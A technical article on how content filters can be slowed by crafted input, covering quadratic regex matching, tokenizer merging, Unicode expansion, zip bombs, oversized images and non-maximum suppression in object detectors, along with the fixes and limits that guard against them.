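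| Letters (*n*) | *n*(*n* + 1)/2 | Normal mode | Hardened mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 0.7 ms | 0.028 ms |
| 5,000 | 12,502,500 | 18 ms | 0.146 ms |
| 10,000 | 50,005,000 | 73 ms | 0.303 ms |
| 50,000 | 1,250,025,000 | 1.8 s | 1.6 ms |

The normal times fit the formula closely, at about 1.4 nanoseconds per step in every row. At that rate, 100,000 letters would take around seven seconds. According to the same post, a public benchmark shows the problem in RE2, Go and Rust too, where doubling the input halves the throughput.

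A search that finds nothing ends the loop, so the total time is quadratic only when there are many short matches, each of which makes the engine read far ahead. A redaction rule can easily cause this. For example, `name:(.*;)?` blacks out the label "name:" and, if a semicolon follows on the same line, everything up to it. On a long line that repeats the label and has no semicolon, the engine reads to the end of the line for every label. The rule `name:[^;\n]*` avoids this because each match includes all the text the engine read to find it, except the character that ended it. When the semicolon is missing, this rule blacks out the rest of the line, which is probably the safer mistake for a redactor.

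Most real patterns are not at risk. iev.ee gives the example of `[A-Z][a-z]+`, whose matches end at the first character that isn't a lowercase letter. A team can check its own patterns for this property in advance, but it can't do this for patterns that users supply.

#### Linear methods and the matches they return

RE#'s hardened mode first reads the text backwards and marks every position where a match could start. It then reads forwards once, following all the possible matches together and finding where each one ends. The pattern limits how many it must follow at a time, so the total work stays linear in the length of the text.

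RE# can return different matches from other engines. Rust's regex library, like most, prefers the alternative that comes first in the pattern, so `Ann|Anna` matches only "Ann" in "Anna" and a redactor would leave the final "a" visible. RE# takes the longest match from the leftmost starting point, regardless of the order of the alternatives. It has no lazy repetition, so a team would have to rewrite a rule such as `id:.*?;` as `id:[^;]*;`. It also doesn't report which part of the text each group in the pattern matched, and its hardened mode rejects lookaround.

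In five tests on ordinary text, the hardened mode was 3.0 to 8.7 times slower than the normal mode, so it is off by default. Its developer recommends it for patterns "from the internet". The Rust version of RE# had not reached a formal 1.0 release at the time of the post, so adopters should expect changes.

Two older methods also avoid the quadratic cost. The nim-regex library stores possible matches until it can determine which to report, which can take up to 16 times as much memory as the text. Hyperscan reports a match as soon as one is complete, without waiting for a longer one. Rust's lower-level library has a similar "earliest" option. Early reporting suits a rule that only checks whether something is present, but it can make redaction incomplete. A search for 13 to 16 digits may stop after 13 digits of a 16-digit card number and leave the last three readable.

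### Large counts inside a pattern

The bound *m* × *n* is only reassuring if *m* is small, and a short pattern can have a very large *m*. Engines usually carry out a count such as `{5}` by making five copies of the item. Nested counts multiply, so the 19 characters of `a{5}{5}{5}{5}{5}{5}` stand for 5<sup>6</sup> = 15,625 copies of "a". A limit on pattern length would not catch this, so Rust's library limits the size of the expanded pattern and rejects anything larger.

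Remembering earlier lists may not help with such patterns. The pattern `#.{1000}` matches a `#` followed by 1,000 more characters, so the engine has to keep track of which of the last 1,000 positions held a `#`. This allows about 2<sup>1000</sup> different lists. A text with irregularly placed `#`s can keep producing new lists, each with up to 1,000 places to update.

In *Counting in Regexes Considered Harmful*, Turoňová, Holík and colleagues (2022) measured how often this matters. They collected real patterns from software projects, intrusion detection rules and other sources, and selected 8,099 whose counts added up to more than 20. Their program analysed each pattern and built a 50 MB text intended to force many large lists. On random text of that size, RE2 normally took 0.14 seconds and Rust 0.07 seconds.

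| Engine | Patterns over 10 s, crafted text | Patterns over 100 s, crafted text | Patterns over 10 s, random text |
|---|---|---|---|
| grep | 1,181 | 216 | 153 |
| RE2 | 1,116 | 110 | 10 |
| Rust regex | 295 | 96 | 70 |
| Hyperscan | 3 | 0 | 2 |

RE2 was therefore slow on about 14% of these patterns. Patterns without large counts were almost always safe. Only seven of some 435,000 took over 100 seconds in any of the automaton-based engines, and none of the seven did so in RE2 or Rust. For one intrusion detection rule with a count of 1,000, RE2 took 228 seconds, or about 4.6 seconds per megabyte. If matching time is spread evenly over the input, a 100 KB post would occupy a worker for nearly half a second. A backtracking engine can take far longer on a few dozen characters, but an attacker can send the 100 KB post repeatedly.

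The last column conflicts with the advice on docs.rs that a pattern big enough to be slow will probably look slow on any text. In the study, random text exposed about a quarter as many slow patterns in Rust as the crafted text did, and under 1% as many in RE2. A benchmark on ordinary posts is therefore not enough to show that a pattern with a large repetition count is safe.

Despite its good result, Hyperscan can be slow on some patterns. Turoňová and colleagues adapted their program to it and tested 1,112 rules with large counts from Snort, an intrusion detection system that can use Hyperscan. With 9,000-byte packets, 32 of the rules ran over 100 times slower than on random traffic. Snort's developers replied that they limit packet length and matching time. The researchers note that these limits may let harmful content at the end of a packet through unexamined.

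The simplest remedy is to count in code. To find a `#` with at least 1,000 characters after it on the same line, a program can find the first `#` and subtract its position from the line's length. A program can also replace the count in the pattern with `*`, but this causes more false alarms. Small counts such as `\d{16}` rarely need either change.

Services that accept patterns from users depend on the engine's own limits, which can have bugs. CIRCL's *CVE-2022-24713 (GCVE-0-2022-24713)* (2022) records a flaw in Rust's regex library that let a crafted pattern bypass those limits and take an arbitrary amount of time to parse.

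### Word lists and Aho–Corasick

Searching for a list of banned words doesn't require this machinery, because the length of every possible match is known in advance. The Aho–Corasick algorithm, published in 1975, finds all the words on a list in one pass through the text. It stores the words as a tree in which words with the same beginning share a branch. Each point in the tree also has a fallback link, which the search follows when the next letter doesn't fit the current branch. The link leads to the longest other beginning that matches the latest letters read.

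With the list "scam", "cam" and "amp", the algorithm reads the text "scamp" like this:

| Letter read | Place in the tree | Words found |
|---|---|---|
| s | s | – |
| c | sc | – |
| a | sca | – |
| m | scam | scam, cam |
| p | amp | amp |

At the "m", the fallback link from "scam" leads to "cam", which is also on the list. No listed word begins with "scamp" or "camp", but one begins with "amp", so at the "p" the algorithm falls back from "scam" to "cam" and then to "am". It never rereads an earlier letter of the text.

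Each letter takes Aho–Corasick at most one step deeper into the tree, and each fallback takes it at least one step up. It can't go up more often than it has gone down, so *n* letters need at most 2*n* steps, plus the work of reporting the words found. For a text of 10,000 characters, that is at most 20,000 steps plus reporting, while searching separately for each of 10,000 words takes up to 100 million character checks (10,000 × 10,000). A backtracking engine given the list as `word1|word2|…` may be no better than the separate searches, since it can end up trying every word at every position.

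The difference in running time is smaller than these counts suggest, because processors have special instructions for finding a single word. In iev.ee's tests, one such search ran at about 35 GB per second. Running ten thousand of these searches in a row would still reduce the effective speed to 3.5 MB per second, while Aho–Corasick ran at about 160 MB per second with a list of 2,663 words.

On that same list, Rust's linear-time regex library was about 3.5 times as fast as Aho–Corasick, and the normal mode of RE#, another linear-time engine, was about four times as fast. iev.ee attributes this to the size of the full Aho–Corasick tree, which doesn't fit well in the processor's fast memory, and expects Aho–Corasick to be faster on smaller lists. A team that already uses a linear-time engine can therefore try the list as one large pattern first. Rereading is not a serious problem here because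 no search has to look further ahead than the longest word.

"Scamp" is harmless, so all three matches in it are false alarms. The filter can avoid them by checking whether the characters just before and after each match are letters, which adds two checks per match. Lists with many nested words ("a", "aa", "aaa" and so on) take longer to process, since several words can end at each letter of the post. If the filter only has to block the post, it can stop at the first real match.

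### How Presidio runs its patterns

Presidio is Microsoft's open-source toolkit for finding personal data in text. It uses "recognizers", each of which looks for one or more types of data with a word list, regexes, a machine-learning model or custom rules. According to the source code in Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer API Reference* as of January 2026, the analyzer runs a language-processing model over the whole text, then calls the recognizers one after another, each on the whole text. If the caller doesn't name the types of data to look for, it runs every recognizer for the text's language.

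This main routine limits neither the length of the text nor the time a recognizer may take. One slow pattern therefore delays every recognizer after it, and the caller gets no results until the last one finishes. Presidio has released new versions since then, so a team should check whether its version limits regex matching time, and to how long. Even with a limit of 60 seconds per match, four slow requests a minute could keep four workers busy.

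Microsoft's *Recognizers Development* advises contributors that taking more than 100 milliseconds for a request of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) is "probably not good enough". A test on 100 tokens is weak evidence of speed on long documents. A recognizer that just meets this target would take 10 seconds for 10,000 tokens if its running time grows linearly, but nearly 17 minutes if it grows quadratically. Contributors should repeat the test at the longest text that the service accepts.

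Presidio can also slow down when it has many findings to check against a list of allowed terms. In exact mode, it goes through the list term by term for each finding, so 10,000 findings and 10,000 allowed terms can take 100 million comparisons. Storing the terms in a hash table would reduce this to one lookup per finding.

A caller can also send extra recognizers or a list of allowed terms written as regexes with a request. An operator who exposes these options to users lets them write the pattern, as happened with Red Hat's detector. Allowed-term regexes run only on the text of each finding, which is usually short but can still be long enough to make a regex with exponential matching time stall.

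A team can use a safer engine without replacing Presidio. In its guide, Microsoft suggests remote recognizers, which run outside the main process, for models whose software conflicts with Presidio's. A remote recognizer could also run a linear-time engine for regexes and an Aho–Corasick search for long word lists.

### Which method for which task

| Task | Suitable method | What to check |
|---|---|---|
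| Block or flag a post with the team's own patterns | Linear-time engine, one search per pattern | No large counts |
| Rule that seems to need lookaround | Simple pattern in a linear-time engine, then a test in code | Old and new rules agree on short strings |
| Rule that needs a backreference | Code, or a backtracking engine with a reviewed pattern and a time limit | Caller can tell "gave up" from "no match" |
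| Redact with the team's own patterns | Linear-time engine | The end of each match is clear without reading far ahead |
| Block or flag with users' patterns | Linear-time engine | Limits on text length and on the expanded size of the pattern |
| Redact with users' patterns | Linear all-matches method, or short texts only | Which text each match covers; memory use |
| Find a long run or a large count | Simple search, then counting in code | Behaviour at line breaks |
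| Search for thousands of fixed words | Aho–Corasick, or one large pattern in a linear-time engine | Speed with the real list; false alarms inside longer words |

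## Normalizing, parsing and tokenizing text

Before applying any rule or model to a post, the filter converts the characters to a standard form and separates the text from the formatting. If the filter uses a language model, it also splits the text into tokens, the units the model accepts. Teams usually take the code for these steps from general-purpose libraries, so a review of the filter's own patterns won't cover that code.

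### Normalizing Unicode

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, often allows several ways to write the same text. An "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by a combining accent, and Latin letters have full-width copies for East Asian typesetting. A word list containing "spam" would miss "ｓｐａｍ". Normalization converts such variants to a single form. NFC joins letters and accents where it can. NFKC also replaces full-width letters, ligatures and the like with ordinary characters, which makes it more useful for matching. Neither form turns a Cyrillic "а" into the Latin letter it resembles, so a filter needs a separate table for look-alikes.

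A few characters stand for whole phrases. U+FDFA is a blessing that Muslims write after the name of the Prophet Muhammad, and NFKC replaces this single character with the full Arabic phrase, which has 18 characters (15 letters and three spaces). In UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, the text grows from three bytes to 33. No character grows by a larger factor under NFKC.

A service that checks length only on arrival could therefore accept 10,000 characters and pass 180,000 to its rules. A linear rule would do 18 times as much work as the operator planned for, and a quadratic rule 324 times as much. A service that checks length only after normalizing may already have spent time and memory on a text of any size, so both checks are needed. The later limit should leave some slack, because a harmless post that uses the blessing ten times grows by 170 characters. Logging both lengths makes abuse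 easy to spot, since their ratio stays close to one for nearly all ordinary posts.

Long runs of combining marks can be slow to normalize even though the text doesn't grow. When several marks follow one letter, the normalizer must put them in a standard order. Code that sorts them by swapping neighbours needs up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 swaps for *n* marks, or about 50 million for 10,000 marks on one letter. The Unicode standard describes a "stream-safe" format that allows at most 30 combining marks in a row. A filter can enforce the same limit before it normalizes the text.

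Redaction software finds a name in the normalized text but must black it out in the original, where it may start at a different position. Code that locates each name by counting characters from the beginning of the text takes quadratic time when there are many names. Storing each normalized character's original position during normalization avoids the recounting.

CPython, the standard implementation of Python, had a quadratic-time check in its decoder for internationalized domain names (IDNA), which can contain non-Latin letters. The decoder normalizes each part of a name and then checks that it doesn't mix right-to-left and left-to-right letters. For every right-to-left letter it found, the old code searched the whole part again for left-to-right ones, so *n* right-to-left letters took *n*² checks. A valid part has at most 63 characters, so it needs at most 3,969 checks. But the decoder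 also accepted names far longer than any valid one, and 100,000 letters would take ten billion checks.

The public record of this flaw, CVE-2022-45061, gives the example of a web server that sends such a name in a redirect. A filter that follows links in posts could receive one this way. Python 3.11.1 and updates to older versions fixed the flaw by searching for left-to-right letters only once. A caller that rejected overlong names before decoding them would have been safe without the update.

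### Parsing Markdown and HTML

A filter has to parse markup because formatting can split a word. A reader sees `sp<b>am</b>` as "spam", but a plain text search for that word doesn't find it. Most formatting comes in pairs of opening and closing markers, and a simple parser looks ahead from each opening marker for the closing one. If there is none, the parser reads to the end of the text, then starts again at the next opening marker, as Stack Overflow's trimming regex did with blanks. For *n* unclosed markers in a row, it reads *n*(*n* + 1)/2 markers in total.

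GCVE's *Inefficient Regular Expression Complexity*, a list of vulnerabilities caused by slow regexes, includes a September 2026 example from NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing. One of NLTK's file readers used regexes that restarted at every opening tag to find paragraphs, sentences and words.

| Unclosed tags | Time |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.014 s |
| 2,000 | 0.057 s |
| 4,000 | 0.231 s |
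| 8,000 | 0.927 s |

Doubling the input roughly quadruples the time, which usually means that one step is quadratic. At that rate, 80,000 tags would take about a minute and a half. NLTK fixed the reader in version 3.10.3.

A parser can avoid the repeated reading by remembering that a search failed. If there is no closing tag of a given type after one position, there can't be one after any later position, so the parser needs to search to the end at most once per type.

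Properly closed markup can also be slow to parse if it is deeply nested. Some parsers find an outer pair of markers, then run again on the text inside it, so they read the innermost text once for every level. With 1,000 opening markers followed by 1,000 closing ones, such a parser reads 2,000 + 1,998 + … + 2 = 1,001,000 markers. Each level also uses memory on the program's call stack, so the process may crash before the slowdown is noticeable.

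A better design reads the text once and keeps a list of the elements that are still open. Stray closing tags can still slow it down. If 1,000 elements are open and a closing tag matches none of them, a simple parser searches the whole list, so 1,000 such tags take a million comparisons. Keeping a count of open elements by name avoids that search. A limit on nesting depth helps with all of these cases, and genuine posts rarely need more than a few dozen levels.

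GitLab's *CVE-2026-33079* (2026) describes a 58-byte document that blocked Mistune, a Markdown parser for Python, for about six seconds. Mistune matched link titles with a backtracking regex that had two overlapping alternatives, so each additional two-character sequence of a certain kind doubled the matching time. GCVE lists times of 0.007 seconds at 38 bytes, 0.18 at 48 and 5.9 at 58. Adding ten more sequences, for a total of 78 bytes, would increase the time to about an hour and 40 minutes.

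No practical length limit would stop a 58-byte document, and timing the parser on long posts would probably not reveal the fault. The fix, included in version 3.2.1, excludes one character from one of the alternatives. With that change, the same input took six microseconds and the parser still passed its existing tests. A team should therefore include the regexes inside its parsers when it reviews patterns, or at least follow the security notices for those parsers.

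The code that reads the web request runs even earlier. In August 2026 GCVE listed a quadratic regex in Hono, a JavaScript web framework. Under the default settings, Hono used the regex to parse a request header. Only the server's limit on header size bounded the regex's running time, and an attacker could send a header of that size without logging in or submitting a post.

### How byte-pair encoding works

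Language models, including guard models, process text as tokens, which are short pieces of text, each with a fixed number. Most current models produce tokens by byte-pair encoding (BPE). The tokenizer starts with single bytes and repeatedly joins two neighbouring tokens into a longer one. It chooses each join using a ranked list of permitted tokens, set during the tokenizer's training. In every round, it makes the highest-ranked join available anywhere in the text.

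GitHub's *So many tokens, so little time* works through the string "abacbb" with the list a, b, c, ac, bb, ab, acbb:

| Tokens so far | Neighbouring pairs to check | Join chosen |
|---|---|---|
| a · b · a · c · b · b | 5 | a + c |
| a · b · ac · b · b | 4 | b + b |
| a · b · ac · bb | 3 | a + b |
| ab · ac · bb | 2 | ac + bb |
| ab · acbb | 1 | none |

The pair "ab" comes first in the text, but "ac" has priority. The tokenizer can't simply work from left to right, because a join near the end can create another possible join earlier in the text.

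The simplest program checks every remaining pair before each join. That takes 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 checks here, and for *n* bytes that shrink to one or two tokens it takes

(*n* − 1) + (*n* − 2) + … + 1 = *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

Stopping earlier saves little work. If the text ends up as eight-byte tokens, the program skips only the checks it would have made while joining those tokens further, which are under 2% of the total. Many programs also keep the tokens in an array and shift all later entries after each join, which adds a second quadratic term to the running time.

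### When the text has no natural breaks

Ordinary text rarely causes this problem because most tokenizers use a regex to split it into words, numbers and punctuation, then run BPE on each piece separately. healeycodes' *What Makes LLM Tokenization Slow?* measured the pieces that GPT-2's regex produces. In the first 32 KiB of *Moby-Dick*, the average piece was 4.3 bytes and the longest was 17 bytes. In 8 MiB of program code, the longest was 89 bytes.

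A 10,000-byte text split into 2,000 five-byte pieces needs at most ten checks per piece, or 20,000 in total, while the same text as a single piece needs about 50 million. The regex may be unable to split a long run of one character, and l0rinc (2024), a contributor to OpenAI's tokenizer library tiktoken, mentions DNA sequences as another natural source of long pieces. The length of the longest piece is therefore a better warning sign than the length of the post.

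The harmony library, which prepares text for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, had this weakness. In *Extremely slow (quadratic) tokenization speed for a sequence of dashes*, dzhulgakov compared version 0.0.4 with Hugging Face's tokenizer for the same model. Both returned the same tokens.

| Dashes | harmony | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.032 s | 0.0013 s |
| 8,192 | 0.134 s | 0.0028 s |
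| 16,384 | 0.561 s | 0.0065 s |
| 32,768 | 2.224 s | 0.0140 s |

The times for harmony fit the formula at roughly four nanoseconds per pair, so 100,000 dashes would take about 20 seconds. People type rows of dashes as dividers, but seldom that long. Below about 1,000 dashes, a fixed time of nearly two milliseconds per call hides the quadratic growth, so a test on short dividers would have missed the problem. The report, issue 79 in the project's tracker, had no assignee and no linked fix in March 2026. A team that uses harmony should repeat the measurement on its own version.

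### Faster ways to merge

The usual fix is to keep the possible joins in a heap, a data structure that returns the best remaining item without searching them all. Each join removes one pair and creates at most two new ones, and adding each new pair to the heap takes about log *n* steps. The tokenizer also links each token to its neighbours, so it can remove one without moving the others. The total time grows as *n* log *n*.

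On ordinary text, healeycodes found that the heap increased the processing time for the *Moby-Dick* sample from 7.01 to 9.25 milliseconds, because scanning four or five bytes is faster than maintaining a heap. Libraries therefore switch methods according to the length of the piece. Since February 2026, Microsoft's .NET tokenizer has used a heap for pieces longer than 128 bytes. In the benchmark published with GitHub's *Add heap-based BPE merge path for large inputs (>128 bytes)* (2026), the time for a 1,000-byte piece fell from 888 to 282 microseconds, while memory use rose from 3.3 to 15.6 KB. Pieces of 127 and 128 bytes took the same time as before.

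tiktoken took longer to repair. In January 2024 l0rinc proposed a sorted structure that made it about 40 times faster on 20,000-character words. The changelog quoted in GitHub's *chore(deps): update tiktoken requirement from >=0.7 to >=0.13.0* (2026) lists a fix for "performance on unusual input" only in version 0.13.0, which was out by May 2026. According to augustasio (2026), in *Add 2-byte pair lookup table to skip hashmap for initial BPE merge*, it uses a heap for pieces of 100 bytes or more.

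Updating the original library doesn't fix versions in other programming languages. *Replace js-tiktoken BPE merge algorithm with faster heap based algorithm* (mikolalysenko, 2024) proposed a similar fix for a JavaScript version and was still open in June 2026.

#### Tokenizing from left to right

GitHub built a tokenizer whose running time grows linearly with the length of the text for any fixed token list. It relies on a property of BPE that removing the last token from a correct tokenization leaves the correct tokenization of the shorter text. The program therefore only has to store the last token for each prefix of the text. For the prefixes of "abacbb", from shortest to longest, these tokens are a, ab, a, ac, b and acbb.

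To find the last token, the program uses an Aho–Corasick search to find every listed token that the text could end with, here "acbb", "bb" and "b". It tests each candidate against the stored token that would come just before it. "bb" would follow "ac", but BPE joins those two into "acbb", so "bb" fails. "acbb" would follow "ab", and BPE doesn't join that pair, so "acbb" passes. Docs.rs' *Byte Pair Encoding*, the library's documentation, reports that with one widely used OpenAI token list the program tests about 1.3 candidates per position on average.

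On random text that the regex could split, GitHub's fastest version was almost four times as fast as tiktoken and about ten times as fast as Hugging Face's tokenizer. Part of its lead over tiktoken came from a faster regex engine. On text that the regex couldn't split, which matters more for security, GitHub's running time grew linearly while tiktoken's grew quadratically. These tests predate tiktoken's fix.

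Linear running time assumes a fixed token list with reasonably short tokens. In *Incremental BPE Tokenization*, Jiang and Gong (2026) built an artificial list with tokens thousands of bytes long and a 2 MB text to match. Two of GitHub's encoders took 15.3 and 23.9 seconds to tokenize the text, while Jiang and Gong's algorithm took 37 milliseconds. An attacker who can only send text can't choose the token list, and 99% of the tokens in the real lists Jiang and Gong examined had at most 21 bytes. The result therefore matters mainly to services that load user-supplied tokenizers.

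Jiang and Gong's algorithm also stores the last token for each beginning of the text, but it arranges the candidates in a tree to search them faster. The valid candidates always form a single path down from the root, and the correct token is the deepest one on that path. Testing a token near the middle of the tree can rule out about half of it. For tokens of up to *t* bytes, this takes about log *t* rounds, each with a search of up to log *t* steps to choose a branch, so processing *n* bytes takes O(*n* log² *t*) time, whatever the text contains. If the longest token has 128 bytes, log₂ *t* is 7, and a text of 100,000 bytes needs on the order of 49 × 100,000 = 4.9 million steps. The simple method needs about five billion checks on an unbroken text of that length.

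The new algorithm gains little speed on everyday text. When it replaced tiktoken's merging code, it ran at 0.96 to 0.99 times the original speed on English and 1.35 to 1.59 times on Chinese, which the regex cuts into longer pieces. The largest speedup, 3.13 times, was for CodeLlama's Hugging Face tokenizer, which doesn't split the text at all.

Once the merging is repaired, the splitting regex is the next thing to check. In one of Jiang and Gong's tests on program code, it used about 80% of the processor time, against 6% for the merging. The regex can also backtrack, like any other. *Add possessive quantifiers to avoid catastrophic backtracking* (l0rinc, 2024) fixed a crash in tiktoken caused by backtracking. In Jiang and Gong's later tests, long runs of a single letter still made the regex for one token list fail with an error before BPE began. A filter has to treat such an error as a missing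 verdict, since nothing has examined the text.

### Counting tokens to enforce a limit

Operators limit how many tokens they send to a guard model because processing them takes a lot of compute. But checking the limit can also be slow, because a tokenizer normally has to process the whole text to count its tokens. A service that rejects anything over 8,000 tokens may spend 20 seconds tokenizing a long run of dashes that turns out to be well within the limit.

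Willison (2024), in *A warning about tiktoken, BPE, and OpenAI models*, recommended cutting the text to a maximum number of characters before counting tokens. This is still sensible with newer tokenizers. A filter that does this must let only the shortened text through, because it has not examined the rest. Snort's limits can similarly leave the end of a packet unexamined.

An operator can often use byte length to check a text against an 8,000-token limit without tokenizing it. Each token in byte-level BPE covers at least one byte, so a text of at most 8,000 bytes can't exceed the limit. According to *tiktoken 0.14.0* (Jain, 2026), a token covers about four bytes on average, so a typical 8,000-token text is about 32,000 bytes long. The operator could reject texts over 64,000 bytes, which is twice that length. This would exclude some texts that are within the token limit but contain very long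 tokens, such as rows of dashes, though few users would need to send them. Both thresholds apply to the text after normalization, and the operator should first subtract any tokens the service adds from the 8,000-token limit.

A byte limit doesn't make a quadratic tokenizer safe. At four nanoseconds per pair, one unbroken piece of 64,000 bytes would still take about eight seconds to tokenize. If the tokenizer can't be replaced, the filter can cut very long pieces before passing them to it. The cuts can change nearby tokens, so the token count may be slightly off.

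Repeatedly counting the tokens in a growing prompt is slow even with a good tokenizer. Suppose a program adds 100 messages of 1,000 characters to a guard model's prompt and recounts the whole prompt after each one. It tokenizes 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000 = 5.05 million characters to build a prompt of 100,000 characters. A program repeats work in the same way when it shortens a text by removing one sentence at a time and recounting.

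Adding up token counts from separate pieces of text is faster but inexact, because a new character can change earlier tokens. With GitHub's example token list, "abacb" becomes three tokens (ab, ac, b), while the longer "abacbb" becomes only two. A program that adds up counts therefore needs a safety margin below the real limit. GitHub's library avoids the trade-off between speed and accuracy by updating the count as text arrives, and it can stop counting once the text passes a given limit.

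When a program splits a long post into chunks for a guard model, a chunk can end in the middle of a character, because characters outside basic English take several bytes and a token may contain only some of them. A simple splitter takes the first 8,000 tokens and drops tokens from the end until it reaches a whole character. According to Docs.rs, someone who finds the right sequence of tokens could make such a splitter return an empty chunk every time. A loop that then restarts from the same place would never finish. The program should check that every chunk moves it forward in the text, and stop with an error if one doesn't.

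## Unpacking files and detecting objects in images

A decompression bomb is a small file that unpacks to an enormous amount of data. Decompression can make an upload millions of times larger, whereas Unicode normalization makes a text at most 18 times as long. The filter's running time is linear in the unpacked size, but most upload limits apply to the packed size.

DEFLATE, the usual compression method in zip archives, can shrink data by a factor of at most 1,032. A 10 MB archive of ordinary files therefore unpacks to about 10 GB at most. Older zip bombs got past this limit by putting archives inside archives, since each layer can multiply the size by up to 1,032 again. Most programs open only the outer layer, but there is good reason for a filter to open them all, since any of them could contain banned content.

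*A better zip bomb* (Fifield, 2019) showed how to exceed the limit with a single layer. A zip archive ends with a list of its files, and each entry points to where that file's data begins. Fifield made the files overlap, so many entries reuse one block of highly compressed data. In the smallest example, 250 files share a block of about 21 kB that unpacks to 21.8 MB, for a total of 5.5 GB. The last column of the table assumes a scanner that processes 100 MB per second.

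| Archive | Upload | Unpacked | Scanning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older nested bomb, outer layer only | 42 kB | 0.6 MB | 6 ms |
| Older nested bomb, all six layers | 42 kB | 4.5 PB | 1.4 years |
| Fifield, small | 42 kB | 5.5 GB | 55 s |
| Fifield, large | 10 MB | 281 TB | 33 days |
| Fifield, with 64-bit extensions | 46 MB | 4.5 PB | 1.4 years |

The unpacked size is largest when about half of the archive holds the shared block and the other half holds the entries that reuse it. Doubling the archive doubles both halves, so the unpacked size quadruples. Scanning time grows linearly with the unpacked size, so it grows quadratically with the size of the upload.

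### How ClamAV was repaired

ClamAV is a free virus scanner that often checks incoming mail. Böck (2019) reported in *clamav*, a message to a security mailing list, that Fifield's sample files caused extremely long scans. Interrupting a scan did not stop the work in ClamAV's background process, and administrators could not shut that process down cleanly. Böck's stopgap was to turn off archive scanning, which would leave compressed files unchecked.

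On 5 August 2019 ClamAV (2019) released a version that detected the overlapping files. By the next day, Fifield had pointed out that slight variations could get past the check. On 21 August ClamAV added a limit on scanning time, two minutes by default. The limit works regardless of why a file is slow to scan, but two minutes is a long time for a filter. If each upload uses the full two minutes, two uploads a minute will keep four workers busy.

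Size limits can end a scan much sooner. According to ClamAV's manual for version 1.5.3, the scanner processes at most 400 MB of data per upload by default, which would take four seconds at 100 MB per second. It also skips files over 100 MB and stops after 17 levels of nesting or 10,000 files in one archive.

By default, ClamAV doesn't flag a file that exceeds the size or nesting limits, so a service may mistake "not fully scanned" for "clean". Turning on `AlertExceedsMax` flags these files, so the service can apply its own policy to them. The part of ClamAV that checks files as programs open them also allows access by default if the scan ends in an error.

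### Counting bytes while unpacking

A filter can reject many decompression bombs early by adding up the unpacked sizes declared in the archive. In Fifield's smallest example, those sizes total 5.5 GB. But Fifield warns that declared sizes can be false, so the filter must also count the bytes it unpacks. It can unpack 64 kB at a time and stop when the running total passes the limit, which keeps the overshoot to at most 64 kB.

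The running total has to cover the whole upload, including inner archives, because separate limits for each archive multiply with each layer of nesting. For example, a limit of 100 files per archive still allows 100 × 100 × 100 = 1 million files in three layers.

These checks belong in the unpacking program. Zip has no single agreed method for finding the list of files, so a separate checker may find different files from the ones the unpacker extracts. Fifield recommends running the unpacker in a sandbox that limits its time, memory and disk space. The sandbox also helps with archives that expand very little but make the parser slow. Automated testing can find such archives. A service that refuses zip files may still need these protections, because some document formats, including LibreOffice's, are zip archives with a different file extension.

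### Checking an image's dimensions

Image files are compressed too. Software commonly holds a decoded image in memory as a grid of pixels, with four bytes per pixel for red, green, blue and transparency. An image of 30,000 by 30,000 pixels therefore needs

30,000 × 30,000 × 4 = 3.6 billion bytes, or 3.6 GB,

whatever the size of the file. A plain picture can be a very small file. PNG images use DEFLATE, and a black-and-white PNG can store each pixel in one bit. That makes 112.5 MB for 900 million pixels before compression and as little as about 110 kB after it. Four workers decoding such images at four bytes per pixel would need 14.4 GB, and more if they make a second copy to resize or rotate each one.

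The width and height are in the file's header, so a filter can multiply them and reject an oversized image before decoding any of it. The limits built into file formats are too high to replace this check. Pillow's *Limits*, part of the documentation for a popular Python image library, lists a maximum of 16,383 pixels per side for WebP, which still allows an image that takes 1.07 GB of memory when decoded.

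Pillow has its own pixel limit, about 89 million by default, but it only gives a warning when an image exceeds this limit. It refuses an image only above twice the limit. At four bytes per pixel, an image just below that higher threshold takes over 700 MB of memory. A team can lower the limit and turn the warning into an error.

Checking only width and height may not catch an animation that uses too much memory. If an animation has 500 frames of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, each frame takes only 4 MB, but a program that keeps them all needs 2 GB. The decoder should count the pixels it produces across all frames and stop at a fixed total.

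Some images don't need decoding at full size. JPEG decoders can directly produce a version with an eighth of the width and height, which would reduce 3.6 GB to 56 MB. However, small faces or number plates may become too small to detect.

### How detectors remove duplicate boxes

After decoding, the filter may run an object detector, a model that looks for things such as nudity, weapons, faces or number plates and draws a box around each one. The filter can then block the image or blur what is inside the boxes. In the common YOLO family of detectors, the neural network does the same amount of arithmetic for every image of a given size, but the step after it can take longer on some images than on others.

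A detector typically proposes several boxes for one object, each with a confidence score. *Can't Slow Me Down* (2025) traces this to training, which usually matches several boxes to each real object. The program drops the boxes with low scores, then removes duplicates from the rest by non-maximum suppression (NMS). NMS keeps the box with the highest score, compares it with all the others and discards those that overlap it too much. It then repeats this with the highest-scoring box it has not yet kept or discarded, until none are left.

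The usual measure of overlap is the area two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. Suppose two boxes are each 10 by 10 pixels, and one is shifted two pixels to the right of the other. They share 80 pixels and cover 120, so the overlap is 80/120 = 0.67. With a typical threshold of 0.45, NMS discards the box with the lower score. If the shift is five pixels, the overlap is 50/150 = 0.33 and NMS keeps both.

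When all *k* candidates are near-copies of one box, NMS finishes after *k* − 1 comparisons. It is slowest when the boxes barely overlap, because each round then keeps one box and eliminates none of the others. The first box needs *k* − 1 comparisons, the next needs *k* − 2, and so on, for a total of *k*(*k* − 1)/2, as with the simplest byte-pair tokenizer.

| Candidates (*k*) | Comparisons |
|---|---|
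| 80 | 3,160 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 |
| 20,000 | 199,990,000 |

### Measured slowdowns

In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) tested whether an attacker could exploit this by creating a pattern that, when added to almost any image, makes a detector propose thousands of boxes for objects that aren't there. They tried it on three versions of YOLO with street scenes and general photographs. For each of three image collections, they used 1,500 images to develop a pattern and another 500 to test it.

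They also ran one version of YOLO on 15 driving videos, using the first 500 frames of each. The average time per frame rose from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, which cut the speed from about 40 frames per second to 16. The time spent on NMS rose from 3 to 40.5 milliseconds, while everything else stayed at 21.7 milliseconds.

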